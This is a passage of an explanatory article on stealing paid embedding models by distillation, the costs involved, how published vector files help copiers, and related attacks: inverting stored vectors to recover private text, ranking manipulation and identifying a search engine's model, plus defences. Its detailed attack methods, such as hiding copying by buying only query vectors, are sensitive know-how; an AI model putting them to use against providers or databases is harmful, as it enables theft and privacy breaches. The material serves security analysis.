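The extra data helped much less with other kinds of text. In the paper's scores for four BEIR datasets (TREC-COVID, NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and SciFact), the BERT base copy of Cohere's model averages 44.5 with 100,000 training texts and 47.4 with 8.7 million, against 53.1 for the teacher. Using 87 times as many texts closed the whole gap on TREC but only a third of it on these four. More text from MS MARCO mostly improves results on MS MARCO, and Tamber and colleagues suggest trying more varied training texts next. The copy's small size may also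 be holding it back.

### Other ways to compare the vectors

Tamber and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss from *Can't Steal?*, a 2022 paper on copying image embedding models. This loss moves the copy's vector for an item closer to the teacher's vector for that item and further from the vectors of other items. For images, it consistently beat the conventional attacks, and by a wider margin when the attacker had little data.

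With text, the contrastive loss did worse than the cosine loss. Using 100,000 texts and Cohere's vectors, the cosine loss gave an average of 52.1 over six test sets. The contrastive loss gave 21.2 at a temperature of 0.01 and 47.1 at 0.05, where temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest competitors. Tamber and colleagues suspect that the contrastive loss does harm when many of the texts are alike, since it pushes apart passages that belong close together. They tried only those two temperatures, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap further, but few copiers would bother to look for it when the cosine loss works without any such setting.

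A copier can also match similarity scores instead of vectors. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) combines this method with ordinary search training for a 480-million-parameter model. For each query, the method converts the teacher's cosines with a set of candidate texts into probabilities, with the highest cosine getting the largest share. It does the same with the student's cosines, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The teacher's and student's vectors can then have different lengths without a linear layer. But the method fixes only how the vectors lie relative to one another, so the reshuffled copy in the honey example would get a perfect score from this loss even though its vectors would be useless alongside the teacher's.

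### Copying two teachers at once

If a copier has vectors from two providers for the same texts, one copy can learn from both. Tamber and colleagues joined Cohere's 1,024 numbers and OpenAI's 3,072 into a single vector of 4,096. Both parts have length 1, so the cosine of two joined vectors is simply the average of the two models' cosines. Searching with the joined vectors therefore lets the models vote, and it works better than either model alone:

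| Average nDCG@10 on six test sets | Cohere | OpenAI | Both joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.1 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| BERT large copy | 56.7 | 55.0 | 57.7 |

On average, the joint copy scored higher than both single copies but lower than both paid models it was trained to copy. It outscored both paid models on only one of the six test sets, the TREC set from 2019. Its one-point gain over the copy of Cohere's model is useful, but small for the cost of a second set of vectors if the copier has to buy them.

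Researchers also combine open teachers in this way. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025), a student with 109 million parameters averaged 80.2% accuracy on eight text classification tasks. It outperformed one open embedding model five times its size, which averaged 73.4%, but scored below most of the larger models in the comparison.

### Copies of open models

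Copying a model whose weights are public is legitimate and common, and the people who do it have improved on the basic method. LEAF, the method of Vujanic and Rückstieß, is quite similar to that of Tamber and colleagues. It averages the states of the last layer, adds a linear layer to match the length of the teacher's vectors, and trains the copy to reproduce them. Its loss is the straight-line distance between the two vectors instead of the cosine loss. After 100 hours of training on one graphics card, the student with 23 million parameters scored 53.9 on 14 BEIR datasets, compared with 56.1 for its teacher.

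On texts held back from training, the student's vectors were still an average distance of about 0.3 from the teacher's. For vectors of length 1, that corresponds to a cosine of about 0.955, close to the copied nectar vector's 0.96. Vujanic and Rückstieß call the amount of error a search can tolerate its robustness margin. In a sample search of 100,000 news articles for "best marvel movie", nine of the student's top ten results were also in the teacher's top ten.

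LEAF's training texts, about 6.6 million in total, were much more varied than those of Tamber and colleagues. They included web pages, news articles, dictionary-style definitions, and questions about shopping and medicine. Vujanic and Rückstieß used queries from MS MARCO but none of its documents. They found that queries improved the student more than documents did, but that the best results needed both.

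This variety may not fully explain why LEAF's tiny student kept 96% of its teacher's BEIR score while the much larger BERT copies kept 89%, because the teachers differ too. On FEVER, where the copy of Cohere's model did badly, the LEAF student scored 86.6 against its teacher's 88.4. A second LEAF model shows how much the teacher matters. This student also has 23 million parameters, but its teacher has 335 million. On a reduced version of FEVER, it scored 72.5 against its teacher's 86.5, and having it embed only the queries raised its score to 81.1. The copy of Cohere's model showed much the same pattern. Vujanic and Rückstieß report that the second student kept 95.8% of its teacher's performance across seven kinds of task, such as classification and clustering. On the ten search datasets included in that figure, it averaged 47.3 against its teacher's 55.4, or 85%. Arctic-embed-xs, an ordinary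 small model that was not trained to copy another, scored 52.7 on the same datasets.

In the best case, though, copying beats training a small model the usual way. Arctic-embed-xs comes from the same developers as LEAF's first teacher and was trained on the same data with the same procedure. It is the same size as the LEAF student but scored 50.9 on BEIR, three points below the student. Vujanic and Rückstieß conclude that large models are better at developing a good arrangement of texts, and that small models can imitate a finished arrangement more easily than they can develop one.

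They also tested whether access to the teacher's internal states would help a copier. They added three older losses that compare the internal states of the two models, such as the attention patterns that determine which words influence which. On a small MS MARCO test, after one pass through the data, these versions scored between 53.7 and 55.3, while the version that used only the output vectors scored 60.7. Longer training might change the order, but there is no sign in these results that an API protects a model by hiding its inner layers.

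Jina AI used copying as the first stage in building two commercial-grade models. In *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026) trained students of about 600 million and 210 million parameters to imitate Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used the cosine loss and a linear layer, and trained on text pairs from more than 300 datasets in over 30 languages. After this stage, both students averaged 54.9 on BEIR, against 61.6 for the teacher. They kept 89% of the teacher's score, the same share as the copies of Cohere's and OpenAI's models, even though their training text was far more varied than MS MARCO.

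Akram and colleagues compared the cosine loss with two alternatives, matching similarity scores and training on pairs of related texts without a teacher. Both alternatives improved faster at first and then levelled off, while the cosine loss improved more slowly but ended with the best search results. They also tried shrinking the teacher's vectors to the student's length instead of lengthening the student's. This failed when training could adjust the shrinking layer, probably because the two models' vectors can then match perfectly if every text gets the same vector. Tamber and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the layer on the student's side.

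In a second stage, Akram and colleagues combined copying with training on queries, correct answers and plausible wrong answers. This raised the BEIR averages to 56.7 and 56.1. A copier could do something similar with MS MARCO's public judgements, but the gain would probably be modest.

The stage also showed that training on vectors made for search produces a copy of the model in its search mode, a limit that applies to published vectors too. Qwen3-Embedding-4B accepts an instruction that describes the task, and the first-stage vectors all came from a search instruction. The copies were poor at clustering (sorting texts into topics), scoring about 45 on a multilingual benchmark, against 57 for the teacher. Akram and colleagues had to copy the teacher again, with an instruction about topics, to reach about 53. Cohere's API likewise has separate settings for search, classification and clustering.

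These open models also weaken one motive for copying a paid one. On the thirteen BEIR datasets that both Tamber and colleagues and Akram and colleagues report, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 averages 55.4, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 54.9, and the smaller of Jina's first-stage copies 56.8. Most of the Jina model's lead over Cohere's comes from ArguAna and Climate-FEVER, where Cohere's model does better with an added instruction, so it is safer to call the models about equal. Someone who only wants search of this quality can legally download an open model. Copying the paid model makes more sense for someone who needs vectors compatible with it.

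### Does it help to share the teacher's design?

Tamber and colleagues found Cohere's model easier to copy than OpenAI's. On the TREC sets, a copy trained on 100,000 of Cohere's vectors did better than one trained on 400,000 of OpenAI's. They suspect this is because Cohere's model is itself a kind of BERT. Cohere has published the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and labels it a BERT tokenizer in its files. The model's vectors also have 1,024 numbers each, like those of BERT large. OpenAI's model accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens and returns 3,072 numbers, which makes BERT an unlikely starting point.

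The conjecture is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it, because it has only two teachers and they differ in other ways that could also explain the results. The output of a BERT base copy can vary in at most 768 independent directions, which is three quarters of the dimensions of Cohere's vectors but only a quarter of OpenAI's. It isn't clear how much this hurts the copy of OpenAI's model, since OpenAI designed its vectors so that customers can cut numbers off the end with some loss of quality. OpenAI's model may also be much larger, or Cohere may have trained its model on more text that resembles MS MARCO.

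Cohere's disadvantage is clear on TREC, especially with few training texts, but on the full set of BEIR datasets, the BERT large copies kept 89% of each teacher's score.

Jina's two students offer a better comparison, because they had the same teacher. The larger one started from Qwen3-0.6B, from the teacher's family. The smaller one started from EuroBERT, which is from a different family and has about a third as many parameters. The two tied on BEIR, which suggests that sharing the teacher's design isn't a big advantage. This comparison isn't clean either, because the EuroBERT student trained with batches twice as large and the Qwen student had extra training on long documents. LEAF doesn't help settle the question. Its first student must have shared a tokenizer with its teacher, because the experiments with internal losses required it.

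Tamber and colleagues advise providers to start from a model that attackers can't guess. The evidence so far suggests this would slow a copier with few vectors more than one with millions. A researcher could test this properly using only open models, by training two students of the same size on the same texts to copy one teacher, with only one student starting from the teacher's own model family.

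## What a free file adds to an attack that is already cheap

Tamber and colleagues point out that Cohere publishes vectors for the MS MARCO v1 passages and the BEIR datasets. They call these files valuable to researchers but warn that the files also make Cohere's model easier to steal "by providing training data for distillation free of cost".

Tamber and colleagues bought their training vectors through the APIs and didn't test published ones, so the warning about published embeddings is an inference from what the bought vectors could do. For the passages, the inference is very safe, because Cohere's files contain the output of the model they copied, embed-english-v3.0, for the same MS MARCO passages, and the training program works the same way on downloaded vectors. It is less clear how much a copier gains by downloading the vectors instead of buying them.

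### The price of the vectors

Tamber and colleagues estimate that their vectors cost $68 from Cohere and $88 from OpenAI. A graphics card like theirs rented for $0.74 an hour, so training would cost $77 for BERT base (104 hours) and $198 for BERT large (268 hours).

| Teacher | Copy | Vectors | Training | Total | Saving if the vectors are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | BERT base | $68 | $77 | $145 | 47% |
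| Cohere | BERT large | $68 | $198 | $266 | 26% |
| OpenAI | BERT base | $88 | $77 | $165 | 53% |
| OpenAI | BERT large | $88 | $198 | $286 | 31% |

The OpenAI rows are hypothetical. The MS MARCO vectors that Lin and colleagues posted come from the older text-embedding-ada-002, so they do not help an attacker copy text-embedding-3-large.

Free vectors would save a quarter to a half of the total, but never more than $88. The share would often be lower, because a copier buys the vectors once and may train several times. Training BERT large three times to find good settings would cost $594 for the graphics card, and the $68 for Cohere's vectors would be only 10% of the total. The table also leaves out the copier's time, which could easily be worth more than all the costs listed.

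The vectors for a small copy cost very little. At $0.10 per million tokens, $68 buys 680 million tokens, or about 74 for each of the 9.2 million texts. The BERT base copy that reached 95% of Cohere's TREC score needed only 100,000 texts. At that average length, their vectors would cost 74 cents, and the six hours of training would cost about $4.44.

The largest free files save an attacker more money. At 104 tokens per passage, Cohere's Wikipedia release of November 2023 comes to 25.7 billion tokens, which would cost $2,569 to embed at $0.10 per million tokens.

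Training on all of the Wikipedia file need not cost more than training on MS MARCO. The BERT large copies went through their 8.7 million texts up to 40 times, or about 25.7 billion tokens, which is about the same as one pass through Wikipedia. That single pass would therefore cost about $198 with a model of the same size, and the free file would save 93% of the $2,767 total. If the passages average 200 tokens, the training cost and the saving both nearly double, and the share saved stays the same.

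But a free file saves copiers only what they would otherwise have spent, and few would have bought 247 million vectors. Cohere's vectors for 6.6 million texts, as many as the LEAF students trained on, would cost $69 at 104 tokens per text, and the buyer could choose more varied texts than an encyclopedia offers.

Cohere's BEIR files may be more useful to a copier than the Wikipedia file, because they contain English vectors for the kinds of text on which the MS MARCO copies fell short. A copy also trained on these files would probably do better outside web search, but its developer would need a different benchmark to measure the improvement, because the copy would already have trained on the teacher's vectors for BEIR's documents.

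### Copying without an account

Some copiers would care more about staying anonymous than about saving $68. Even a free trial of Cohere's API requires an account, according to the company's pricing guide, and trial keys allow only limited use. Once a copier has an account, the provider can hold them to its terms of service, log their requests and cut off their access.

Someone who downloads a public file has no such relationship with the provider, so Cohere has no account to close or log to examine later. It sees at most a higher download count, and not even that if the copier uses a mirror. The copier may still have to follow a licence.

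A download also avoids the API's limits on volume, although these are generous. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page lists limits that rise with a customer's use and spending. An account one step above the free tier can send a million tokens a minute, enough to embed all the texts that Tamber and colleagues used in a little over 11 hours. The 25.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia would take about 18 days at that rate, or less than two days in the highest tier. Training BERT large takes 11 days, so the limits would add little to the total time for a copier who needs only MS MARCO.

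A file makes the most difference once the provider has stopped selling the model. Cohere announced in *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) that requests to embed-multilingual-v2.0 would fail from 4 April 2026. That model, earlier named multilingual-22-12, produced the 2022 Wikipedia and MIRACL files. Nobody can now buy its vectors from Cohere, but anyone with a mirror of the files can still train a copy of the model.

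Under the rules in Cohere's *Deprecations*, the company announces a shutdown in advance and first closes the model to new customers. Anyone who used the model within 90 days of the announcement keeps access until the shutdown date. A copier with that access can still buy vectors, but anyone who arrives later has only the published files.

The third-generation models, which produced the BEIR and MS MARCO files, will presumably be retired too. Oracle planned to retire them from on-demand use in its cloud on 30 September 2026, according to its *Model Retirement Dates (On-Demand Mode)*, but in April Cohere was still recommending them as replacements for the second generation.

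However, the files are indispensable mainly for copying retired models, which have little commercial value left. A retired model no longer earns API revenue, so the provider loses little if someone copies it. There isn't much demand for a copy either. A company could use one to keep searching documents it embedded with embed-multilingual-v2.0, but it could re-embed ten million passages of 104 tokens with embed-multilingual-v3.0 for $104, about half the cost of training a BERT large copy.

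### What only a buyer can get

While a model is on sale, the API gives a copier several things that a file doesn't:

| | Published file | API |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | $0.10 or $0.13 per million tokens for the two models that Tamber and colleagues copied |
| Account with the provider | No | Yes |
| Provider's record | At most a download count | Requests linked to an account |
| Choice of texts | Public collections that the publisher chose | Any text the copier has |
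| Typical length of text | About 100 to 300 tokens in the largest files | Up to the model's limit |
| Query vectors | Few or none in the largest files | As many as the copier wants |
| Cohere models available | Second and third generation | Those still on sale, including the newest |
| After the model's retirement | Still usable | Requests fail |

The choice of texts is probably the most valuable of these. A copier who wants to search court judgments or repair manuals can have the paid model embed a sample of them and train on the result. At 74 tokens each, 100,000 short passages cost less than a dollar to embed. They can also test an early version of the copy, see which kinds of text it handles worst, and buy more embeddings of those. Someone with only the published files has to hope that what the copy learns from web pages and encyclopedia articles carries over to the texts they want to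 search.

The length of the passages in the largest public files may also limit what a copy can learn. They are much shorter than the 512 tokens that Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 accepts, and OpenAI's model accepts far more. A copy trained only on these files would have no examples of how the teacher embeds a whole report or contract.

The largest files also contain too few query vectors. The TREC RAG release, for example, has only one query for every 68,000 passages. Someone copying Cohere's model needs more than that, because the copy has to learn how the model embeds queries as well as documents.

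A copier could fill this gap very cheaply by downloading the passage vectors and buying only the query vectors. If the 809,000 MS MARCO training queries average ten tokens, Cohere's vectors for them cost about 81 cents. The copier would need an account, but the order would be about 1% of the size of the one Tamber and colleagues placed, and so much less likely to attract attention. The published file would then be most useful for hiding the scale of the copying.

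No file Cohere has published helps anyone copy its newest models. Cohere's release notes, which include *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*, describe two of them, Embed 5 Pro and Embed 5 Fast. Both accept up to 128,000 tokens, can embed images as well as text, and return vectors of 256 to 2,048 numbers. A copier has to buy these vectors, but even at twice the per-token price of embed-english-v3.0, embedding a dataset the size of MS MARCO would cost only $136.

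OpenAI, by contrast, still describes text-embedding-3-large as its most capable embedding model and charges $0.13 per million tokens for it. The copies that Tamber and colleagues trained from it in 2024 therefore imitate a current product. A large public set of text-embedding-3-large vectors would be more useful to a copier than vectors from a model that its provider has already replaced.

### Signs that people train this way

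The software for this kind of training has become more convenient. The May 2026 release notes for sentence-transformers, an open-source library for training embedding models, introduce EmbedDistillLoss, a function that compares a student's vectors with precomputed teacher vectors (*pypi sentence-transformers 5.5.0*). It uses cosine distance by default and can add a layer to match the teacher's number of dimensions. Tamber and colleagues used essentially the same method.

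The user supplies a table with a column of texts and a column named "label" for the teacher's vectors. In Cohere's Wikipedia files, the vector column is named "emb", so a copier has little to do beyond renaming it. The library doesn't save the extra layer with the finished model, so a copier who needs it for compatibility has to save it separately.

None of this shows that anyone is copying paid models. The example in the release notes uses an open model as the teacher, and the notes cite Jina, which used the method to train its v5 models. The library already had a function that compared vectors by their squared error.

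The same release also includes instructions and template scripts for AI coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and these may lower the cost of copying more than the published vectors do. A user can ask an agent in plain language to train an embedding model, and the instructions cover distillation. This reduces the labour and expertise a copier needs, which could easily cost more than the vectors.

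A public model card on Hugging Face describes what may be an actual copy of a Cohere model, and the model's name presents it as a Cohere distillation. Its developer trained a small six-layer BERT on Wikipedia passages, each labelled with a vector of 1,024 numbers, using EmbedDistillLoss with cosine distance. The training ran for 100,000 steps of 32 texts each, which was about 1.67 passes through the data, so the set must have held about 1.9 million texts.

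The match is fairly rough. Near the end of training, the loss on held-out texts was 0.202. If the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity, the student's vectors had an average cosine of about 0.80 with their targets, compared with about 0.955 for the first LEAF student. The card includes no search scores, so the effect on search quality is unknown.

The card doesn't state where the labels came from. Each label has 1,024 numbers, which fits Cohere's third-generation models, and one sample text describes wrestling matches in 2023, so the labels can't all come from Cohere's 2022 files. They may come from Cohere's November 2023 Wikipedia release, but several of the sample texts have more than 1,000 characters, while the English passages in that release average fewer than 500. The developer may instead have bought the vectors through the API or used another model that returns 1,024 numbers.

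The model card is therefore weak evidence that anyone has trained a copy from published vectors. It shows that someone with modest equipment could try, since the model is small and the training short. The lack of better evidence isn't very reassuring, because a copier who wanted to avoid the provider's attention would have no reason to publish a card.

### Could a copier simply pay?

The strongest reason to think the files hardly matter is that the vectors are so cheap to buy. Anyone who can rent a graphics card for 268 hours can probably afford another $68 for vectors. Taking the files down would not make copying a live model much harder, and an attacker who bought vectors instead would have a better choice of texts.

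Many customers don't need to buy extra training data. A company that has embedded ten million of its own documents and kept the texts already has ten million text–vector pairs. It paid for these pairs in its normal business, and they cover exactly the kind of material it wants to search. The terms of service may forbid training on them, but the company doesn't need Cohere's published files. Such a company is also among those with the most use for a compatible copy.

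I would expect the files to matter more to copiers who can't pay openly than to those who can't afford to.

A rival company can easily afford $68, but it has a lot to lose if the provider's logs show that it bought nine million vectors and then released a very similar model. Someone whose account the provider has closed also has trouble buying vectors under their own name. With a public file, neither needs a false name or an intermediary.

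Withdrawing a file would at best push such copiers towards the API, where the provider has some chance of noticing them. The benefit depends on whether the provider can tell copiers from customers who embed millions of documents for ordinary reasons. It also depends on the file not being mirrored elsewhere, and several of Cohere's older files already are.

### Is the copy worth having?

Another reason for doubt is that open-weight models have caught up with the paid models whose vectors are public. This was already happening in 2024. Tamber and colleagues cite an open model built on BERT base that averaged 55.1 on the search tasks of MTEB, a widely used embedding benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 55.0 for Cohere's embed-english-v3.0.

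Open models have improved since then. Even the smaller of Jina's students performs about as well as both paid models, and its open teacher, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, would give better general search than an imperfect copy of either.

The comparison with the newest paid models is less clear. Cohere reports major gains for Embed 5 over Embed 4 on financial filings, code, multilingual search and documents with many images, but its release notes include no scores that can be compared with those of open models. A copy of Embed 5 might therefore be worth more than a copy of embed-english-v3.0. But the published files don't help anyone copy Embed 5, and the objection holds for the models they do cover.

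An open model can't replace a copy that has to be compatible with existing vectors, but saving money is a poor reason to train such a copy. At $0.10 per million tokens, a ten-token query costs a ten-thousandth of a cent. A company that spent $266 on a BERT large copy of Cohere's model would have to run 266 million queries to recover the money. With free vectors, it would still have to run 198 million. Neither figure includes the cost of running the copy.

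Privacy and speed are better reasons to copy a model, though Cohere now meets part of this demand itself. Embed 5 Pro and Embed 5 Fast produce compatible vectors, so a customer can embed documents with the more accurate model and queries with the faster one. Unless the customer pays for a private deployment, it still has to send queries to a model that Cohere controls.

Some attackers need a copy of one particular model. Tamber and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to push a web page up the rankings of a search engine that uses a paid embedding model. The attacker could use a copy to test different wordings privately, then publish the one that ranks highest, hoping the original model ranks it highly too. Even a better open model would be less useful for this, because it might rank the page differently.

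## Harms to others: recovering private text and manipulating search results

Attackers can use text–vector pairs to harm a provider's customers as well as the provider. Many companies store vectors of private documents, such as emails or medical notes, with outside firms that run vector databases. An attacker with pairs from the same embedding model can learn to turn those vectors back into text, which the companies often keep to themselves on the assumption that the vectors alone reveal nothing. A copy of the model could also help someone write web pages that rank higher in search results than they deserve.

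### Turning vectors back into text

The same pairs of texts and vectors used to train a copy of an embedding model can also train an inverter, which learns to produce a text from its vector. Once trained, the inverter works on any vector from the original model, including vectors in a stolen database whose texts the attacker has never seen. The public collection isn't at risk, because anyone can already read it.

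Early inverters recovered some of a text's words but not their order. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built a much better inverter called Vec2Text. One model guesses the text from the stolen vector. Vec2Text then embeds this guess with the original embedding model, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to write a better guess. The correction step then repeats. In one example, about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and the fourth matched the original sentence exactly.

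Morris and colleagues trained one version for an open model called GTR-base, using 5 million Wikipedia passages, and two for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, using MS MARCO. These are their best results on held-out texts from the same collections. BLEU measures how much two texts overlap in short word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
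| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% | 97.3 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | MS MARCO, up to 32 tokens | 60.9% | 83.4 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | MS MARCO, up to 128 tokens (81 on average) | 8.0% | 55.0 |

The GTR-base version also worked on hospital notes, which it had not seen in training. The notes were cut to 32 tokens and contained invented patient names. It recovered 89% of the full names and the entire text of 26% of the shortened notes.

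Text length is the main limit on recovery. On BEIR, Vec2Text scored a BLEU of 95.5 on Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, but only 14.5 on news articles cut to 128 tokens. Companies often embed longer texts. Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and found the same weakness with longer texts. They also recovered some strings from a leaked list of passwords, so the method doesn't depend entirely on guessing plausible sentences.

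In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text for two newer paid models, again on the MS MARCO passages. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions of 60 to 80 characters from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small vectors and 18.5% from Mistral's mistral-embed vectors. For health questions and requests of the same length, they recovered 47.4% and 31.6%. The health texts were not patient records, and many may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which an inverter can complete with little information from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how much the inverter could guess this way.

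Training the OpenAI version took about 62 hours on five graphics cards of the type that Tamber and colleagues used. At $0.74 an hour per card, that would cost about $228, so an inverter is about as cheap to train as a copy.

Vec2Text also needs the embedding model during the attack, to embed each new guess. In one test, it recovered 52.0% of texts exactly with this feedback and 4.2% without it. Published vectors can't supply the feedback because they don't cover the new guesses. A copy of the model could, and Morris and colleagues suggest training one for this purpose, but they didn't test it.

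A copy would probably be good enough to recover a text's subject and many of its words, but not every detail. In the Nabo Gass example, the second guess had a cosine of 0.99 with the target vector but still gave the wrong birthday. The first LEAF student, one of the more accurate copies, had an average cosine of about 0.955 with its teacher, so its errors could easily hide the small differences between a nearly correct guess and an exact one.

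### Attacks with few pairs or no queries

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, studied an attacker who has some leaked pairs but can't query the model. They trained a stand-in by adding a linear layer to an open embedding model and fitting it to 8,000 pairs. The stand-in could then embed any amount of other text, which gave them more data for training an inverter.

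The inverter scored between 13 and 22 against text-embedding-ada-002 on Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of the original wording is recovered in the right order. Without the stand-in, it scored between 6 and 14. These scores are low, and the inverter did worst on the longest sentences.

It did much better on the opening sentences of hospital notes, using 4,000 leaked pairs from an open model. It recovered the patient's age in 99% of cases and the disease in 79%, compared with 8% and 19% without the stand-in. These sentences are short and formulaic, typically giving the patient's age, sex and history in that order. The leaked pairs also came from the same collection of notes, so the attacker had already seen thousands of similar sentences, an advantage that someone with only Cohere's Wikipedia vectors would not have.

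Even fewer pairs can be enough to recover text. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) first trains an inverter for an open model, which requires no pairs from the paid one. It then uses up to 1,000 pairs to fit a linear map from the paid model's vectors to the open model's. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, this gave a Rouge-L of 41, against 7 for random vectors. The inverter scored only 54 on the open model's own vectors, so the mapping lost relatively little. Vec2Text scored below 20 when trained on only 1,000 pairs.

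Some attacks need no pairs. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, use a language model to propose texts and keep those whose vectors are closest to the target. They report a leakage rate above 80% on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't have to train an inverter for it.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, do without both pairs and queries. Their method, vec2vec, takes a large set of vectors from an unknown model and a set from a known one, made from different texts, and learns to translate between them. Training favours a translation that meets three conditions:

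- Translated vectors look like real vectors from the other model.
- Translating a vector there and back returns it close to where it started.
- Texts that were similar before the translation are still similar afterwards.

Vec2vec can work because embedding models trained on different data arrange texts in similar ways. For 18 of 20 pairings of open text models, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others at least 91% of the time. On medical records, which differ a lot from the Wikipedia-based training texts, the rate was between 1% and 60% for 18 of the 20 pairings. Jha and colleagues also ran an inverter on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. For the best pairings, it revealed some information from 80% of the emails, though sometimes little more than the subject.

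Training vec2vec is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. It also needs many stolen vectors. In one test, 50,000 worked almost as well as a million, but 10,000 were nearly useless. An attacker who knows which model made the vectors and has as few as a thousand pairs from it can more easily use the linear map of Chen and colleagues.

| Attack | Pairs from the embedding model | Queries during the attack |
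|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Millions | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Thousands | No |
| Chen and colleagues | About 1,000 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Yes |
| Jha and colleagues | None, but many stolen vectors | No |

### Protecting a database of vectors

A database owner can make text harder to recover by adding random noise to the vectors before storing them. When Morris and colleagues added a little noise, Vec2Text's BLEU fell to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. But they had trained Vec2Text on vectors without noise, and Zhang and colleagues' method still worked at the same noise level. More noise makes search worse, and *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes this trade-off as a continuing problem for such defences.

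Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each number to eight bits also made Vec2Text less accurate while preserving search quality. Rounding saves storage too, which makes it an attractive precaution, but they tested it only against Vec2Text. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports a stronger effect from transforming the vectors, which cut Rouge-L from 77 to about 20 and reduced search recall by about 1%. However, Chen and colleagues tried several established defences against their own attack and found none that worked.

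Another defense is to apply a secret rotation to all the vectors. Like the reshuffled copy in the honey example, the rotated vectors keep their dot products, so search works as before, but an ordinary inverter can't recover text from them. In a test on deleted database entries, *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports a Rouge-L of 7 for rotated vectors. The score rose to 22, about the same as with no protection, when the attacker had the rotation key, which may well be stored on the same server as the vectors.

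*SHARD* (2026) warns that an attacker may not need the key, because a few known pairs can be enough to realign the vectors. Published files don't contain those pairs, since the provider made its vectors before the customer rotated anything. The attacker would have to know some of the texts in the database.

Encryption is safer as long as the key stays secret. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that attempts to decode encrypted vectors produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original text.

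### Writing passages to rank highly

Someone who wants to promote a web page can use a copy of the model to test different wordings in private. Because they have the copy's weights, they can also calculate which changes would raise the page's score instead of guessing.

Tamber and colleagues cite earlier work that used imitations to attack ranking models, but they didn't test whether a passage written to rank highly on a copy also ranks highly on the original. How well such an attack works against Cohere's or OpenAI's model is still conjecture.

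Their search results give some indirect evidence of how accurately the copies place passages. When the BERT large copy embedded the passages and the paid model embedded the queries, the BEIR average was 47.3 for Cohere and 49.7 for OpenAI, compared with 52.8 and 52.5 when the paid models embedded both. The copies therefore place most ordinary passages roughly where the originals do. On FEVER, though, the score for Cohere fell from 89.0 to 71.7, so the copy can be quite inaccurate when used to find the best match among several million passages.

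Passages written to exploit the copy will probably transfer to the original less well than ordinary ones. Suppose the original would score each of a hundred wordings at 0.70, while the copy's scores are off by up to 0.05 in either direction. The attacker picks a wording that the copy scores at almost 0.75, but the original still scores it at 0.70. The more wordings the attacker tries, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of the copy's errors.

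If the provider still sells the model's vectors, the attacker can avoid this problem by buying them for the best few candidates and checking their real scores. Even then, a high score doesn't guarantee a high position, because many search engines re-order the top results with a second model.

### Finding out which model a search engine uses

An attacker who wants to use pairs of texts and embeddings, or a copied model, must first know which embedding model the target uses. Companies sometimes disclose this, and the length of a stolen vector narrows the possibilities. *Embedding Inference Attack* (July 2026) shows that search results can also reveal the model.

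The attack requires a system that searches a public collection and shows which documents it found. The attacker runs the same query on the same collection with each candidate model and rules out any candidate that finds a different set of documents. The attacker repeats this with new queries until one model is left.

The main test used 13 open models and about 7,400 MS MARCO passages. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions were each enough to tell all the models apart, and with five documents, 4,547 were. All 11 strings of random letters that the researchers tried succeeded, and most of them still worked when a second model re-ordered the results. In a chatbot built on the same kind of search, the language model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the system still showed the documents it had retrieved.

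The system's owner can refuse to return documents whose similarity to the query is too low. A minimum cosine of 0.6 stopped all the random strings and left only 194 of the 1,249 questions useful. This cutoff didn't affect search quality for one large model, but for another it reduced recall in the first thousand results from 54% to 2%. The owner could also hide the retrieved documents, but then users couldn't check where an answer came from.

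The researchers didn't test any paid models. To include one as a candidate, an attacker would need its vectors for the whole collection, and published files supply these for MS MARCO and Wikipedia. The attacker would still have to buy a few query vectors. A copy of the paid model would be a poor substitute, because the attack rules out any candidate that returns even one different document, and copies often return different documents.

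### How much the published files add

Published embeddings make little difference to any of these attacks while the model is still on sale. A thousand text-embedding pairs, enough for the method of Chen and colleagues, would cost about a cent through the API, and the attacker could choose texts that resemble the stolen ones. Vec2Text needs millions of pairs, but it also has to query the model during the attack, so the attacker needs an account anyway unless a copy of the model proves good enough. Morris and colleagues have already released a trained inverter for text-embedding-ada-002, and it is more useful to an attacker than the MS MARCO vectors that Lin and colleagues posted.

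The files allow an attacker who has stolen a database to use the methods of Huang or Chen and their colleagues without an account. It isn't clear how well this would work on private documents, because Huang and colleagues took their known pairs from the same collections as the texts they attacked. The paid models in the results above were also from OpenAI and Mistral, not Cohere.

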